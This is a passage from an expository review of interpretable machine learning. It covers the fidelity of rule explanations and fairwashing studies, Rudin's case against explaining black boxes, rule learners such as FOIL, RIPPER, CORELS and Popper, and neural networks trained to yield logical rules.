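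An attention layer decides which earlier brackets are relevant by comparing lists of numbers that represent them. The researchers compressed these lists to as few as four numbers each. The simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns, but it diverged considerably on new ones, which the original still handled almost perfectly. The compressed numbers seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lose finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar sequences. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

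Another simplification caused the opposite error, making the original model look better than it was. Friedman and colleagues forced the layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original well on familiar and new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting.

The gap also appeared in models that predicted the next character of computer code. When the models were trained on Java, the simplified and original versions agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Simplifying one attention component that helped to copy words from earlier in the code had the largest effect. On repeated words, agreement was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because ordinary code has other clues about which bracket comes next.

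Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only one component at a time, so their figures may not apply to large models. Their simplified models were not rule sets, but researchers have long used one of the same techniques, clustering internal values, to extract rules from recurrent networks.

### The same answers for different reasons

Rules can match a network's outputs without using the same features. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with a model whose two inputs are always equal. The model outputs "yes" if the second input is at least zero, and the explanation outputs "yes" if the first is. Fidelity is perfect, but the explanation uses the wrong input. If the second input were a person's race and the first an acceptable feature that correlated with it, the explanation would hide the model's use of race.

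*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) separates external fidelity, which is how closely the models' outputs agree, from internal fidelity, which is how closely the models agree in the way they reach those outputs. Internal fidelity is hard to measure. A common method ranks the features by their importance to each model and calculates how well the two rankings match. This would expose the swapped input in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, but it is a crude test, because two models can both rank income first even if one favours high incomes and the other low ones.

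Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features each, and first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored the two features the students wanted. They also built three high-fidelity explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules.

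In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| Shown to the students | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First explanation | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| Second explanation | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
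| Third explanation | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

The instructions warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations. Each version had only about ten readers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between about 10% and 70% or more is large. In their written reasons, the students mainly cited whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. In a follow-up, six other students could request different explanations, including one organised by race and gender, and only one of the six trusted the model.

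The third explanation misleads because the other model makes the decisions. If a court ran the explanation's rules instead, they would accurately describe its decisions and would not use race or gender as conditions. But about 98% of the decisions would be the same, so much of any racial disparity in the outcomes could remain.

Companies could deliberately exploit the gap between a model's outputs and its reasons. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short decision lists that agree with a black box but are less unfair. It does this by penalising disagreement, unfairness and length together.

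LaundryML searched for decision lists that imitate two random forests, each a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. One forest predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a decision list that agreed with it on 90.8% of people and had a gap of only 5.8 points. In a separate ranking of features by importance, gender fell from second in the forest to last in the list. The other forest predicted reoffending, with a gap of 17 points between racial groups. The best list had a gap of 8 points but agreed with the forest on only 74.8% of people, so an auditor who checked its fidelity would have had good reason to reject it.

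An explanation can have high fidelity and still remove the gap between two groups in the model's answers. At 90.8% fidelity, the explanation changes 9.2% of the answers. If the groups are equally large and every change narrows the gap, those changes can reduce it by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than enough to remove a gap of 13. If one group is smaller, the possible reduction can be larger.

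A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), covered four datasets, four kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. Explanations at most half as unfair as the black box had a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card default. The credit result is less alarming than it sounds, because the credit models had gaps of 4 points or less and halving them required few changes. The reoffending models had much larger gaps on most measures, so halving them lowered fidelity more.

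The manipulated explanations had about the same fidelity for people outside the group they were designed for, and for other black boxes trained on the same task. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that a drop in fidelity is unlikely to reveal the manipulation. They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among high-fidelity explanations. If the range is wide, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair.

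### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Findings like these support a broader argument against explaining black boxes at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read from the start. The argument has five premises:

1. A readable model need not be less accurate than a black box.
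2. An explanation cannot be completely faithful to what the black box computes. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.
3. Explanations often leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network, but not how the network used them. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.
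4. People find it hard to combine a black box's output with information that the model lacks. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it properly.
5. A black box with an explanation makes decisions more complicated and mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses over 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of them, independently of one another, about 73% of its surveys will contain at least one error. Developers also have two models to check instead of one.

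The fourth premise and the point about typing errors are objections to opaque or complicated models, whether or not anyone tries to explain them. A readable rule set with 130 inputs would suffer from the same typing errors. The third premise applies less to extracted rules than to saliency maps, because a rule shows how each feature is used.

The second premise is the main objection to post-hoc explanation. One of Rudin's two arguments for it is that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot know when to trust it. But anyone who can run both the rules and the network can compare their answers for a particular case and discard the explanation if they differ. This comparison can't establish that the rules and the network reach the same answer for the same reasons.

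Rudin also uses COMPAS to show that an explanation can rely on a feature the original model may not use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The explanation may therefore have made COMPAS look less fair than it is, the opposite of fairwashing, which makes a model look fairer than it is.

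Some extraction methods are exact, which is one reply to Rudin. Zhou noted in 2004 that several researchers had claimed fidelity of 100% or as close to it as they wished, and NN2Rules guarantees 100% for the networks it covers. This is stronger than the perfect fidelity in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, which held only for inputs that actually occur. NN2Rules matches the network on every possible input, including those that break the usual correlations between features, so its rules cannot swap one feature for another without changing some answer.

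Rudin partly allows for this, since a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the network. But Rudin also assumes that such an explanation would make the network interpretable, and the 12,802 exact rules for adult income show that it may not.

The other reply is that people sometimes need to understand a network they cannot replace. A regulator may need to investigate decisions that a lender has already made, and a new, readable model would not show how the old one made them. Bewley compares an extracted model to a scientific instrument for examining a black box, and says the instrument should display its uncertainties. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly recommends improving and testing such explanations within stated limits, and points out that human experts' explanations can be unreliable too.

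*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises, and then answers, critics who still argue that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a separate mechanism produces the explanation, with no formal connection to the original model. Neither criticism fits every form of rule extraction, because the subset method and NN2Rules derive their rules from the network's own weights. Both apply better to surrogates fitted only to a network's outputs.

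## How are rules learned by search?

A direct rule learner searches for rules that fit the labelled examples. Testing every possibility is practical only for tiny tasks. A rule can require a yes/no feature, require its absence or ignore it, so three features allow 27 different rules and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. A rule set can combine any number of these. Golea showed that finding the smallest rule set that fits the data is NP-hard, so some learners settle for good rules that may not be the best. Others find the best rules by proving that they can skip large groups of candidates.

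### One rule at a time

A rule covers an example if all its conditions hold for that example. Separate-and-conquer, a strategy that Michalski pioneered, finds a rule that covers some positive examples and no negative ones, removes the positives the rule covers, and repeats until no positives remain.

In the loan data, the positives are cases 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The single condition "guarantor" covers every positive except case 7 and covers no negatives, so it is a finished rule. A second rule, requiring both a steady income and low debt, covers case 7 and no negatives, which completes the rule set. The second rule needs both conditions because case 5, a negative, also has a steady income, and case 3, another negative, also has low debt.

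With more features, the learner needs a way to choose between conditions. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Induction of Logic Programs*, describe FOIL, which starts with a rule that has no conditions and repeatedly adds one with a high information gain. If a rule covers p positives and n negatives, and k positives remain covered after the new condition, then:

- I = −log₂(p / (p + n))
- gain = k × (I before − I after)

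I is 0 when the rule covers only positives, and it rises as the share of positives falls. Multiplying by k favours conditions that keep many positives. The empty rule covers all eight loan cases, five of them positive, so I starts at 0.678.

| Condition | Positives covered | Negatives covered | I after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Steady income | 3 | 1 | 0.415 | 0.79 |
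| Low debt | 3 | 1 | 0.415 | 0.79 |
| No steady income | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.64 |
| High debt | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.64 |
| No guarantor | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1.32 |

FOIL therefore chooses "guarantor". One positive and three negatives remain for the second rule, so I starts at 2. "Steady income" and "low debt" each have a gain of 1, so FOIL may pick either one first, and it adds the other next.

Choosing conditions one at a time can fail when they are useful only in combination. Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Of the four possible cases, "first switch up" covers one positive and one negative, so its gain is zero, and an irrelevant feature could score just as well. FOIL saves a few promising alternatives and returns to them if it can't finish a rule, but once it finishes one, it doesn't go back to look for a better one.

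### Pruning rules with RIPPER

Real data contain errors and coincidences. If one borrower with a guarantor fails to repay, a learner that refuses to cover any negatives has to add a condition that excludes this borrower, such as where they live, even if that condition is useless for new applicants. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, introduced RIPPER, which tests each new rule on examples that it didn't use to grow the rule:

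1. Divide the remaining examples at random, with two-thirds for growing a rule and one-third for pruning it.
2. Add conditions by FOIL's gain until the rule covers no negatives in the growing set.
3. Delete conditions from the end of the rule if this raises (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the positives and negatives that the rule covers in the pruning set.
4. Remove every example that the rule covers and start the next rule.
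5. Stop when no positives remain, or when the description length is more than 64 bits above its lowest value so far. The description length is the number of bits needed to write down the rules and correct their mistakes.
6. Go back to each rule, grow a replacement and an extended version, and keep whichever of the three gives the shortest description.

For example, suppose step 2 produces "guarantor and lives in the north". In the pruning set, this rule covers 44 people who repaid and 6 who did not, for a score of 0.76. "Guarantor" alone covers 90 who repaid and 10 who did not, for a score of 0.80, so RIPPER deletes the second condition.

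The pruning score is one of Cohen's changes to an earlier algorithm, IREP. IREP's score ranked a rule that covered 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives above one that covered 1,000 positives and one negative. IREP had a lower error rate than C4.5rules, an established rule learner, on 11 of 37 benchmark problems and a higher one on 23. RIPPER with two rounds of step 6 had a lower error rate than C4.5rules on 21 of the problems and a higher one on 15, a difference that could be due to chance.

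RIPPER's clear advantage was speed. On an artificial task with 500,000 examples and many wrong labels, it took 61 minutes of computing time, while Cohen estimated that C4.5rules would need about 79 years. C4.5rules begins with rules from an unpruned decision tree, and on noisy data their number grows in proportion to the number of examples. RIPPER usually begins with a rule set of about the right size.

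### Optimal rule lists

Neither FOIL nor RIPPER can show whether a better set of rules exists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds a rule list with the lowest possible score and proves that no other list scores lower. The score is the error rate on the training data plus a fixed penalty for each rule, not counting the default rule.

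With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the list "if guarantor, repaid; else if steady income and low debt, repaid; else not repaid" scores 0.02 because it has two rules and makes no errors. "Guarantor" alone gets case 7 wrong, an error rate of 0.125, so it scores 0.135. The second rule is worth adding if the penalty is below 0.125.

CORELS builds lists from the top and calculates the lowest score that any completion of a partial list could have. A list that starts with "if steady income, repaid" gets case 5 wrong. Later rules apply only to people the first rule doesn't cover, so they cannot correct this error, and every list that starts this way scores at least 0.135. Once CORELS has found the list that scores 0.02, it can discard all of these lists without scoring them.

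A list that starts with "if guarantor, repaid" has no errors yet, but its penalty is already 0.01, and each further rule adds another 0.01, so no extension can have a penalty below 0.02. The same is true of lists that start with any other rule, so after checking the lists with at most one rule, CORELS has proved that its two-rule list is optimal.

Larger problems require further bounds:

- Each rule must classify at least a minimum share of the data correctly, equal to the penalty, or removing it would improve the score. With a penalty of 0.005 and 6,217 training records, a rule has to get at least 32 records right.
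- If two partial lists contain the same tests in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one. For 1,000 candidate tests and up to ten rules, this reduces the maximum number of lists to check by a factor of about 360,000.
- If two people have the same features but different outcomes, every list gets at least one of them wrong. Without this bound, the researchers had to abandon their runs on data about reoffending.

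Once CORELS has evaluated or discarded every list, it returns the best one with a certificate of optimality. Angelino and colleagues obtained such certificates on three datasets. One held records of 6,907 people in Florida and was used to predict reoffending. The other two held 29,595 and 325,800 records of police stops in New York and were used to predict whether officers would find a weapon. The table shows average times for the smaller New York set, with 46 candidate tests.

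| Penalty per rule | Rules in the best list | Time to find the list | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

CORELS spends most of its running time proving that its list is optimal. A lower penalty on length makes the proof much harder because CORELS must also rule out longer lists. The proof applies only to the training data and the tests that CORELS was allowed to use. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases, and the optimal lists for predicting reoffending were correct for only two-thirds of the people withheld from training.

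The same method could find optimal rule sets. Angelino and colleagues point out that if every rule in a list predicts the positive class, the list is equivalent to a DNF formula.

Finding an optimal decision tree is a closely related problem. DL8.5, from 2020, combines bounds like those in CORELS with dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored solutions to subproblems. For example, people with a guarantor and a steady income form the same group whichever feature the tree tests first, so the program needs to find the best subtree for them only once. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that MurTree, from 2022, significantly reduced running times through further use of dynamic programming.

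Researchers are still trying to make these searches more useful when stopped early and more practical for large problems. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that stopping a search early typically leaves an incomplete or unbalanced tree, which can be worse than one from a simple greedy method. According to the paper, the first method to handle numbers directly, without first turning them into yes/no features, appeared in 2022. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) tries to make larger problems manageable by reducing the number of features and examples. A tree that is optimal for the reduced data is guaranteed to be optimal for all the data only if the method can also show that the omitted parts would not have changed the answer.

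### Relational rules and Popper

Inductive logic programming (ILP) extends the search to relational rules. The learner starts with background knowledge (known facts and rules) and searches for a hypothesis, which is a set of rules that, together with this knowledge, implies every positive example and no negative one.

Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced Popper in *Learning programs by learning from failures*. Popper generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to constrain what it generates next. *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP* (2026) calls Popper the state-of-the-art ILP system.

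Two invented families illustrate the loop. In one, Ann and Al are Bob's parents, and Bob is Cal's parent. In the other, Fay is Dan's parent, and Dan is Eve's parent. The background knowledge includes these facts and the fact that Ann, Fay and Eve are female. The task is to learn what a grandmother is. The positive examples are that Ann is Cal's grandmother and Fay is Eve's. The negative examples are that Al is not Cal's grandmother and Ann is not Eve's. The table shows three hypotheses that Popper might test.

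| X is Y's grandmother if… | Result | What Popper can discard |
|---|---|---|
| X is Y's parent | Too specific: misses both positives | The same rule with extra conditions, such as "and X is female" |
| X is Z's parent and Z is Y's parent | Too general: covers both positives, but also Al and Cal | This rule together with any other rules, such as "or X is Y's parent" |
| X is Z's parent, Z is Y's parent and X is female | Covers both positives and no negatives | Nothing, since this is the solution |

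If a hypothesis misses a positive example, Popper discards its specialisations, because adding a condition to a rule can only reduce what the rule covers. Popper also discards the generalisations of any hypothesis that covers a negative example, because adding a rule can only increase what the hypothesis covers. The second hypothesis in the table is too general, but its specialisations remain available, and one of them is the solution.

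Popper compares hypotheses by how they are written, treating one rule as more general than another if, after substituting for its variables, all its conditions appear in the other. This test misses some cases where one rule implies another, but no algorithm can decide implication between such rules in every case. Popper also tests shorter hypotheses before longer ones, so the first solution it finds is as short as possible.

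More recent versions of Popper search for parts of a solution separately. They save any hypothesis that covers at least one positive example and no negatives, then look for the smallest combination that covers all the positives, as *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) explains. On the loan data, Popper would save "guarantor" and "steady income and low debt" and combine them. Unlike separate-and-conquer, it doesn't have to commit to the first good rule. The paper adds a way to avoid testing equivalent hypotheses, such as two copies of a rule with different variable names. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) instead reduces the number of hypotheses before the search begins.

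Popper is also used as a component in other systems. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses it to learn a table of how relations combine, then checks a language model's reasoning against the table. For example, an entry might be that the mother of someone's father is that person's grandmother.

### Recursion, invented predicates and noise

A recursive rule refers to the relation it defines. "Ancestor" needs two rules: X is Y's ancestor if X is Y's parent, and X is Y's ancestor if X is the parent of some Z who is Y's ancestor. Recursion is difficult for learners that add one rule at a time, because testing the second rule requires knowing who Z's descendants are before the definition is complete. FOIL looks up Z's descendants in the training examples, so it can miss the rule if too many ancestor pairs are absent from them. Popper avoids this by testing both rules together as a program.

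Recursive programs can also run forever. The rule "X is Y's ancestor if X is Y's ancestor" is true, but running it never produces an answer. FOIL allows a recursive condition only if each step provably moves to a smaller case, such as a shorter list. Popper discards programs in which every rule is recursive, because they have no rule to end the recursion.

Recursion often works best with predicate invention, in which the learner creates a relation that nobody supplied. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) gives the example of learning "even number" from "zero" and "next number". The learner invents a relation between a number and the one two after it, then uses it to define an even number as either zero or two more than another even number.

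Inventing predicates can also make programs much shorter. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of learning "grandparent" when the only available relations are "mother" and "father". Without a new predicate, the learner needs four rules with eight conditions in total, one rule for each combination of mothers and fathers. If it invents a predicate that means "parent", it needs only three rules with four conditions in total. The reduction is larger for great-grandparents, where three rules with five conditions replace eight rules with 24.

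The 2020 version of Popper could not invent predicates, but an extension called POPPI can. The learner gives its new relation an arbitrary name such as "inv1", and the reader has to work out that it means "parent". *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* proposes using language models to suggest names. A plausible but wrong name could mislead readers, much as a wrongly labelled kernel can in NeSyFOLD.

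*ADVENT* (2026) also uses language models to invent the predicates. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says this approach should help, but describes solving predicate invention with language models as a research programme, not a finished result. A logic system can check that an invented predicate is consistent with the examples, but consistency doesn't show that the predicate corresponds to anything real.

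Noise is a particular problem for a learner that must fit every example. If someone had wrongly recorded Al as Cal's grandmother, the second hypothesis in the family example would have fitted all the data, and Popper would have learned "grandparent" instead. If someone had wrongly recorded that Fay is not Eve's grandmother, Popper would have rejected the correct rule. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) adapts Popper to imperfect data. ILASP3, another ILP system, attaches a penalty to each example, so it can leave an example unexplained if explaining it would add more to the length of the rules than the penalty. CORELS also balances errors against length.

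### What the designer supplies

Each of these methods searches a space of rules that a designer has defined. For Popper, the designer provides the background knowledge, lists the predicates that may appear in a rule's conclusion and conditions, and limits the number of variables, conditions and rules. If the designer of the family example had left out "female", no rule could have distinguished Ann from Al.

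Including every predicate that might help makes the search much larger. A two-place predicate, which relates two things, can take any of v variables in each place, so p such predicates allow p × v² possible conditions. With three variables, the family example has nine possible conditions for "parent" and three for "female", or twelve in total. The table compares how many combinations of conditions a single rule could have in this example and in a task with ten two-place predicates and five variables.

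| Maximum conditions per rule | Family example | Ten predicates, five variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 250 |
| 2 | 78 | 31,375 |
| 3 | 298 | 2,604,375 |
| 4 | 793 | 161,487,125 |

These figures are for one rule. With up to three conditions per rule, the larger task allows about 3.4 trillion pairs of rules. Many candidates are pointless, such as rules that require X to be X's own parent. Designers can exclude some of these by specifying types or other constraints.

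Some systems reduce the space further with metarules, which are templates for the form of a rule. Under the "chain" template, a relation holds between A and B if a second relation holds between A and some C, and a third between C and B. "Grandparent" fits this template, but the grandmother rule in the table does not, because it has a third condition. As Cropper and Morel note, the main difficulty is knowing which metarules to provide. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) objects that many existing systems depend on restrictions chosen to suit the concept they are supposed to discover. Its system has no dedicated templates for recursion or arithmetic operations.

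The choice of language matters just as much for rule lists. The original reoffending data put everyone under 25 in a single age group. Angelino and colleagues split this group into narrower ones, and several of their optimal lists then used the rule "if aged 18 to 20 and male, predict reoffending", which could not be expressed with the original categories.

They also ran CORELS on the larger set of police stops with and without information about location, using the same penalty of 0.01. Both resulting lists predicted a weapon if the officer had seen a suspicious object. The list with location information also predicted one if the stop was on transit authority property, while the list without it did so if the stop was indoors. CORELS certified each list as optimal for the tests available in that run.

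## How are rules learned by gradient descent?

The search methods either include a condition in a rule or leave it out. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, cannot make such all-or-nothing choices because it adjusts weights in small steps. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Researchers therefore build networks in which every possible condition has an adjustable weight, train them, and turn the weights into rules.

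### Soft rules and the discretisation gap

Let each input x be 1 if a condition is true and 0 if it is false, and give it a weight w between 0 and 1. One common design uses these two kinds of unit:

- soft "and" = the product, over all inputs, of 1 − w(1 − x)
- soft "or" = 1 minus the product, over all inputs, of 1 − wx

In the "and" unit, an input with a weight of 1 contributes its value x to the product, so a single false condition makes the output 0. An input with a weight of 0 contributes 1, so it has no effect. Weights between 0 and 1 give a condition partial influence, and the output changes smoothly with the weights, as gradient descent requires.

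A layer of soft "and" units followed by a soft "or" unit has the form of a rule set. For the loan data, one "and" unit could have a weight of 1 on "guarantor", and another could have weights of 1 on "steady income" and "low debt". If all other weights in these units are 0 and the "or" unit gives both "and" units a weight of 1, the network is exactly the loan rule set.

Training rarely ends with weights of exactly 0 or 1, so developers round them. The resulting change in behaviour is called the discretisation gap. Suppose a soft "and" unit has three inputs, each with a weight of 0.45, and answers "yes" when its output is above 0.5. All three weights round to 0.

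| True inputs | Number of cases | Output before rounding | Answer before rounding | Answer after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 0.30 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | no | yes |

Before rounding, the unit computes "at least two of three". Rounding leaves a rule with no conditions, which always applies, so it agrees with the original unit on only four of the eight cases. If "at least two of three" were the correct answer, rounding would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%.

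Rounding the weights up instead would give "all three", which is right in five cases. Even the best single "and" rule, such as "the first and second inputs are true", is right in only six cases. Three rules are needed to express what the soft unit computes, one for each pair of inputs. The subset method would find all three, but rounding turns each unit into a single rule.

### Hard steps during training

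One way to avoid this gap is to use units that output only 0 or 1 throughout training. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (Qiao, Wang and Lin, 2021) does this with the Decision Rules Network, which has a layer of 50 rule units and one "or" unit. A rule unit adds up the weights of its true inputs, subtracts the sum of its positive weights, and adds 1. It outputs 1 if the result is exactly 1, which happens only when every input with a positive weight is true and every input with a negative weight is false. Otherwise it outputs 0.

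For example, suppose a unit has weights of 0.7 for a steady income, 1.3 for low debt and 0 for a guarantor. An applicant with a steady income and low debt gives 2.0 − 2.0 + 1 = 1, so the rule applies. Low debt alone gives 1.3 − 2.0 + 1 = 0.3, so the rule doesn't apply. Only the sign of each weight matters, so the developers can read the rule without rounding the weights.

Learning rules directly makes training harder because a small change in a weight usually leaves a yes/no output unchanged. The gradient is then zero and gives no direction for improvement. Qiao and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the hard step but adjusts the weights largely as if the step were not there. These adjustments are approximate because they do not follow the true gradient of the error.

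A condition drops out of a rule only if its weight is exactly zero, which ordinary training seldom achieves. The network therefore learns an on/off mask for each weight, and a penalty on the number of rules and conditions pushes these masks toward off. Training alternates between improving the rules and selecting which ones to keep.

Qiao and colleagues compared the network with RIPPER and a conventional six-layer neural network. The table shows results for three of their four datasets, with size measured as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions.

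| | Telescope signals | Adult income | Home equity credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Rules Network accuracy | 84.4% | 83.0% | 69.7% |
| RIPPER accuracy | 82.2% | 81.7% | 69.7% |
| Conventional network accuracy | 87.1% | 84.3% | 70.6% |
| Decision Rules Network size | 109 | 86 | 14 |
| RIPPER size | 189 | 118 | 73 |

The Decision Rules Network was clearly more accurate than RIPPER only on the telescope data. Its rule sets were smaller, but on the adult income data its rules averaged 13.5 conditions each, which is a lot to read. Its lead over column generation, a more recent search method, was about one percentage point or less on all three datasets. The experiment shows that gradient descent can compete with search, but not that it is much better.

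### Pruning and thresholding in neural DNF-MT

In a more recent model, the units are soft during training and become hard afterwards. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) uses this model to learn policies, which are rules for choosing actions in a game or other environment. The network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples.

The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a number called the bias, then squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. For an "and" unit, the bias is the size of the largest weight minus the sum of the sizes of all the weights. For an "or" unit, the sign is reversed. The bias starts at a tenth of its full value and grows during training, because the network may fail to learn any rules if the units behave too much like strict logic gates from the start.

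After training, the developers turn the network into rules in four steps:

1. Prune the network by deleting every connection that it can lose without changing its behaviour. If the policy chooses actions at random, allow small changes in their probabilities.
2. Choose a threshold, set every weight smaller than it to 0, and set the others to 6 or −6. Replace the gradual outputs with hard steps.
3. Prune again.
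4. Write each remaining unit as a rule.

Baugh and colleagues prove that the network and the rules are equivalent once all the weights are 6, −6 or 0. An "and" unit with k conditions has a bias of 6 − 6k. Each condition that holds adds 6 and each one that fails subtracts 6, so if m conditions fail, the total is 6(k − m) − 6m + 6 − 6k = 6(1 − 2m). This is positive only if m is 0, so the unit switches on exactly when all its conditions hold. A similar argument covers "or" units.

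The translation also works from rules to weights, so people can edit the rules and load them back into the network. In one game, an agent had to open three doors to reach the end of a corridor. The researchers changed what the agent had to do at the goal, edited the rules by hand and converted them back into weights. The edited network finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining, while a conventional network trained on the original game failed.

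The proof does not cover changing the trained weights to 6, −6 or 0, the step where the discretisation gap appears. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% for the trained network to 40.8% for the rules. The preferred action differed from a reference strategy in 28% of situations, up from 20%. In a taxi game, the processed networks failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starts.

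In the corridor game, 26 of 32 training runs learned the task, and 25 of those 26 produced working rules. In the one that didn't, thresholding changed the output of an "or" unit with weights of about 1.3, 0.8 and 4.3. In one situation, only the input with the smallest weight was true, and the unit's total was about −1.3, so it stayed off. Thresholding raised all three weights to 6, the total became 6, and the unit switched on. The rules then recommended two actions at once.

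For policies that choose actions at random, Baugh and colleagues threshold only the "and" units and let the final layer keep its ordinary weights. The written policy then lists the probability of each action for each combination of "and" units that can occur. Ten units can have up to 1,024 combinations, so the policy can be long even though its conditions are exact.

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) replaces the thresholding step with a method called disentanglement and reports better performance on a range of real-world classification tasks. It also learns the cut-off points in conditions such as "income above 30,000", which the Decision Rules Network needs in advance.

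### Łukasiewicz networks

The networks that Leandro trains towards whole-number weights use a logic developed by Jan Łukasiewicz, in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1:

- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)
- not x = 1 − x

A unit in these networks adds its weighted inputs and its bias, then clips the total to the range 0 to 1. With two weights of 1, it computes exactly "and" if its bias is −1, giving max(0, x + y − 1), and exactly "or" if its bias is 0. A weight of −1 negates an input. More generally, a unit with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 is an "and" if its bias is 1 − p and an "or" if its bias is n.

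A unit with whole-number weights also needs a suitable bias to compute an "and" or an "or". With three weights of 1 and a bias of −1, for example, it computes "at least two of three" on yes/no inputs, which is neither. Leandro's procedure splits such a unit into two-input units and keeps the closest formula it finds. For this unit, the closest formulas, such as "the first input, and either the second or the third", give the correct output for seven of the eight input combinations.

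Leandro compares three ways of driving the weights to whole numbers:

- Levenberg–Marquardt training uses information about how the errors respond to all the weights together, so it can take large steps towards a solution. A function that pulls weights towards whole numbers gets stronger near the end. The weights may still fail to settle.
- Straight-through estimation keeps ordinary weights in the background but computes every output with rounded ones. Weights above 1/3 become 1, those below −1/3 become −1, and the rest become 0.
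- Proximal regularisation first trains the network normally, then adds a penalty that favours small weights and is zero only if every weight is 0, and another, w²(1 − w²), that is zero at −1, 0 and 1.

The Levenberg–Marquardt networks also have shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The units that add them always have two weights of 1, so they are exact "and" or "or" units whenever their bias is −1 or 0. On the heart disease data, nine out of ten runs reached whole-number weights with shortcuts, and none did without them.

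The table shows average accuracy over ten runs. The MONK datasets are artificial tasks about classifying robots. The other two methods always reached whole-number weights.

| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Proximal | Levenberg–Marquardt runs reaching whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
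| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

These accuracies are low. On five of the six datasets, the proximal networks gave every case the same answer. The Levenberg–Marquardt figure for breast cancer comes from unrounded networks because no run produced a formula.

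The best result was on MONK-3, where one Levenberg–Marquardt run found the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which was 97.2% accurate. The same method averaged only 71.4%. This formula was also the only one in all the experiments that needed no approximation.

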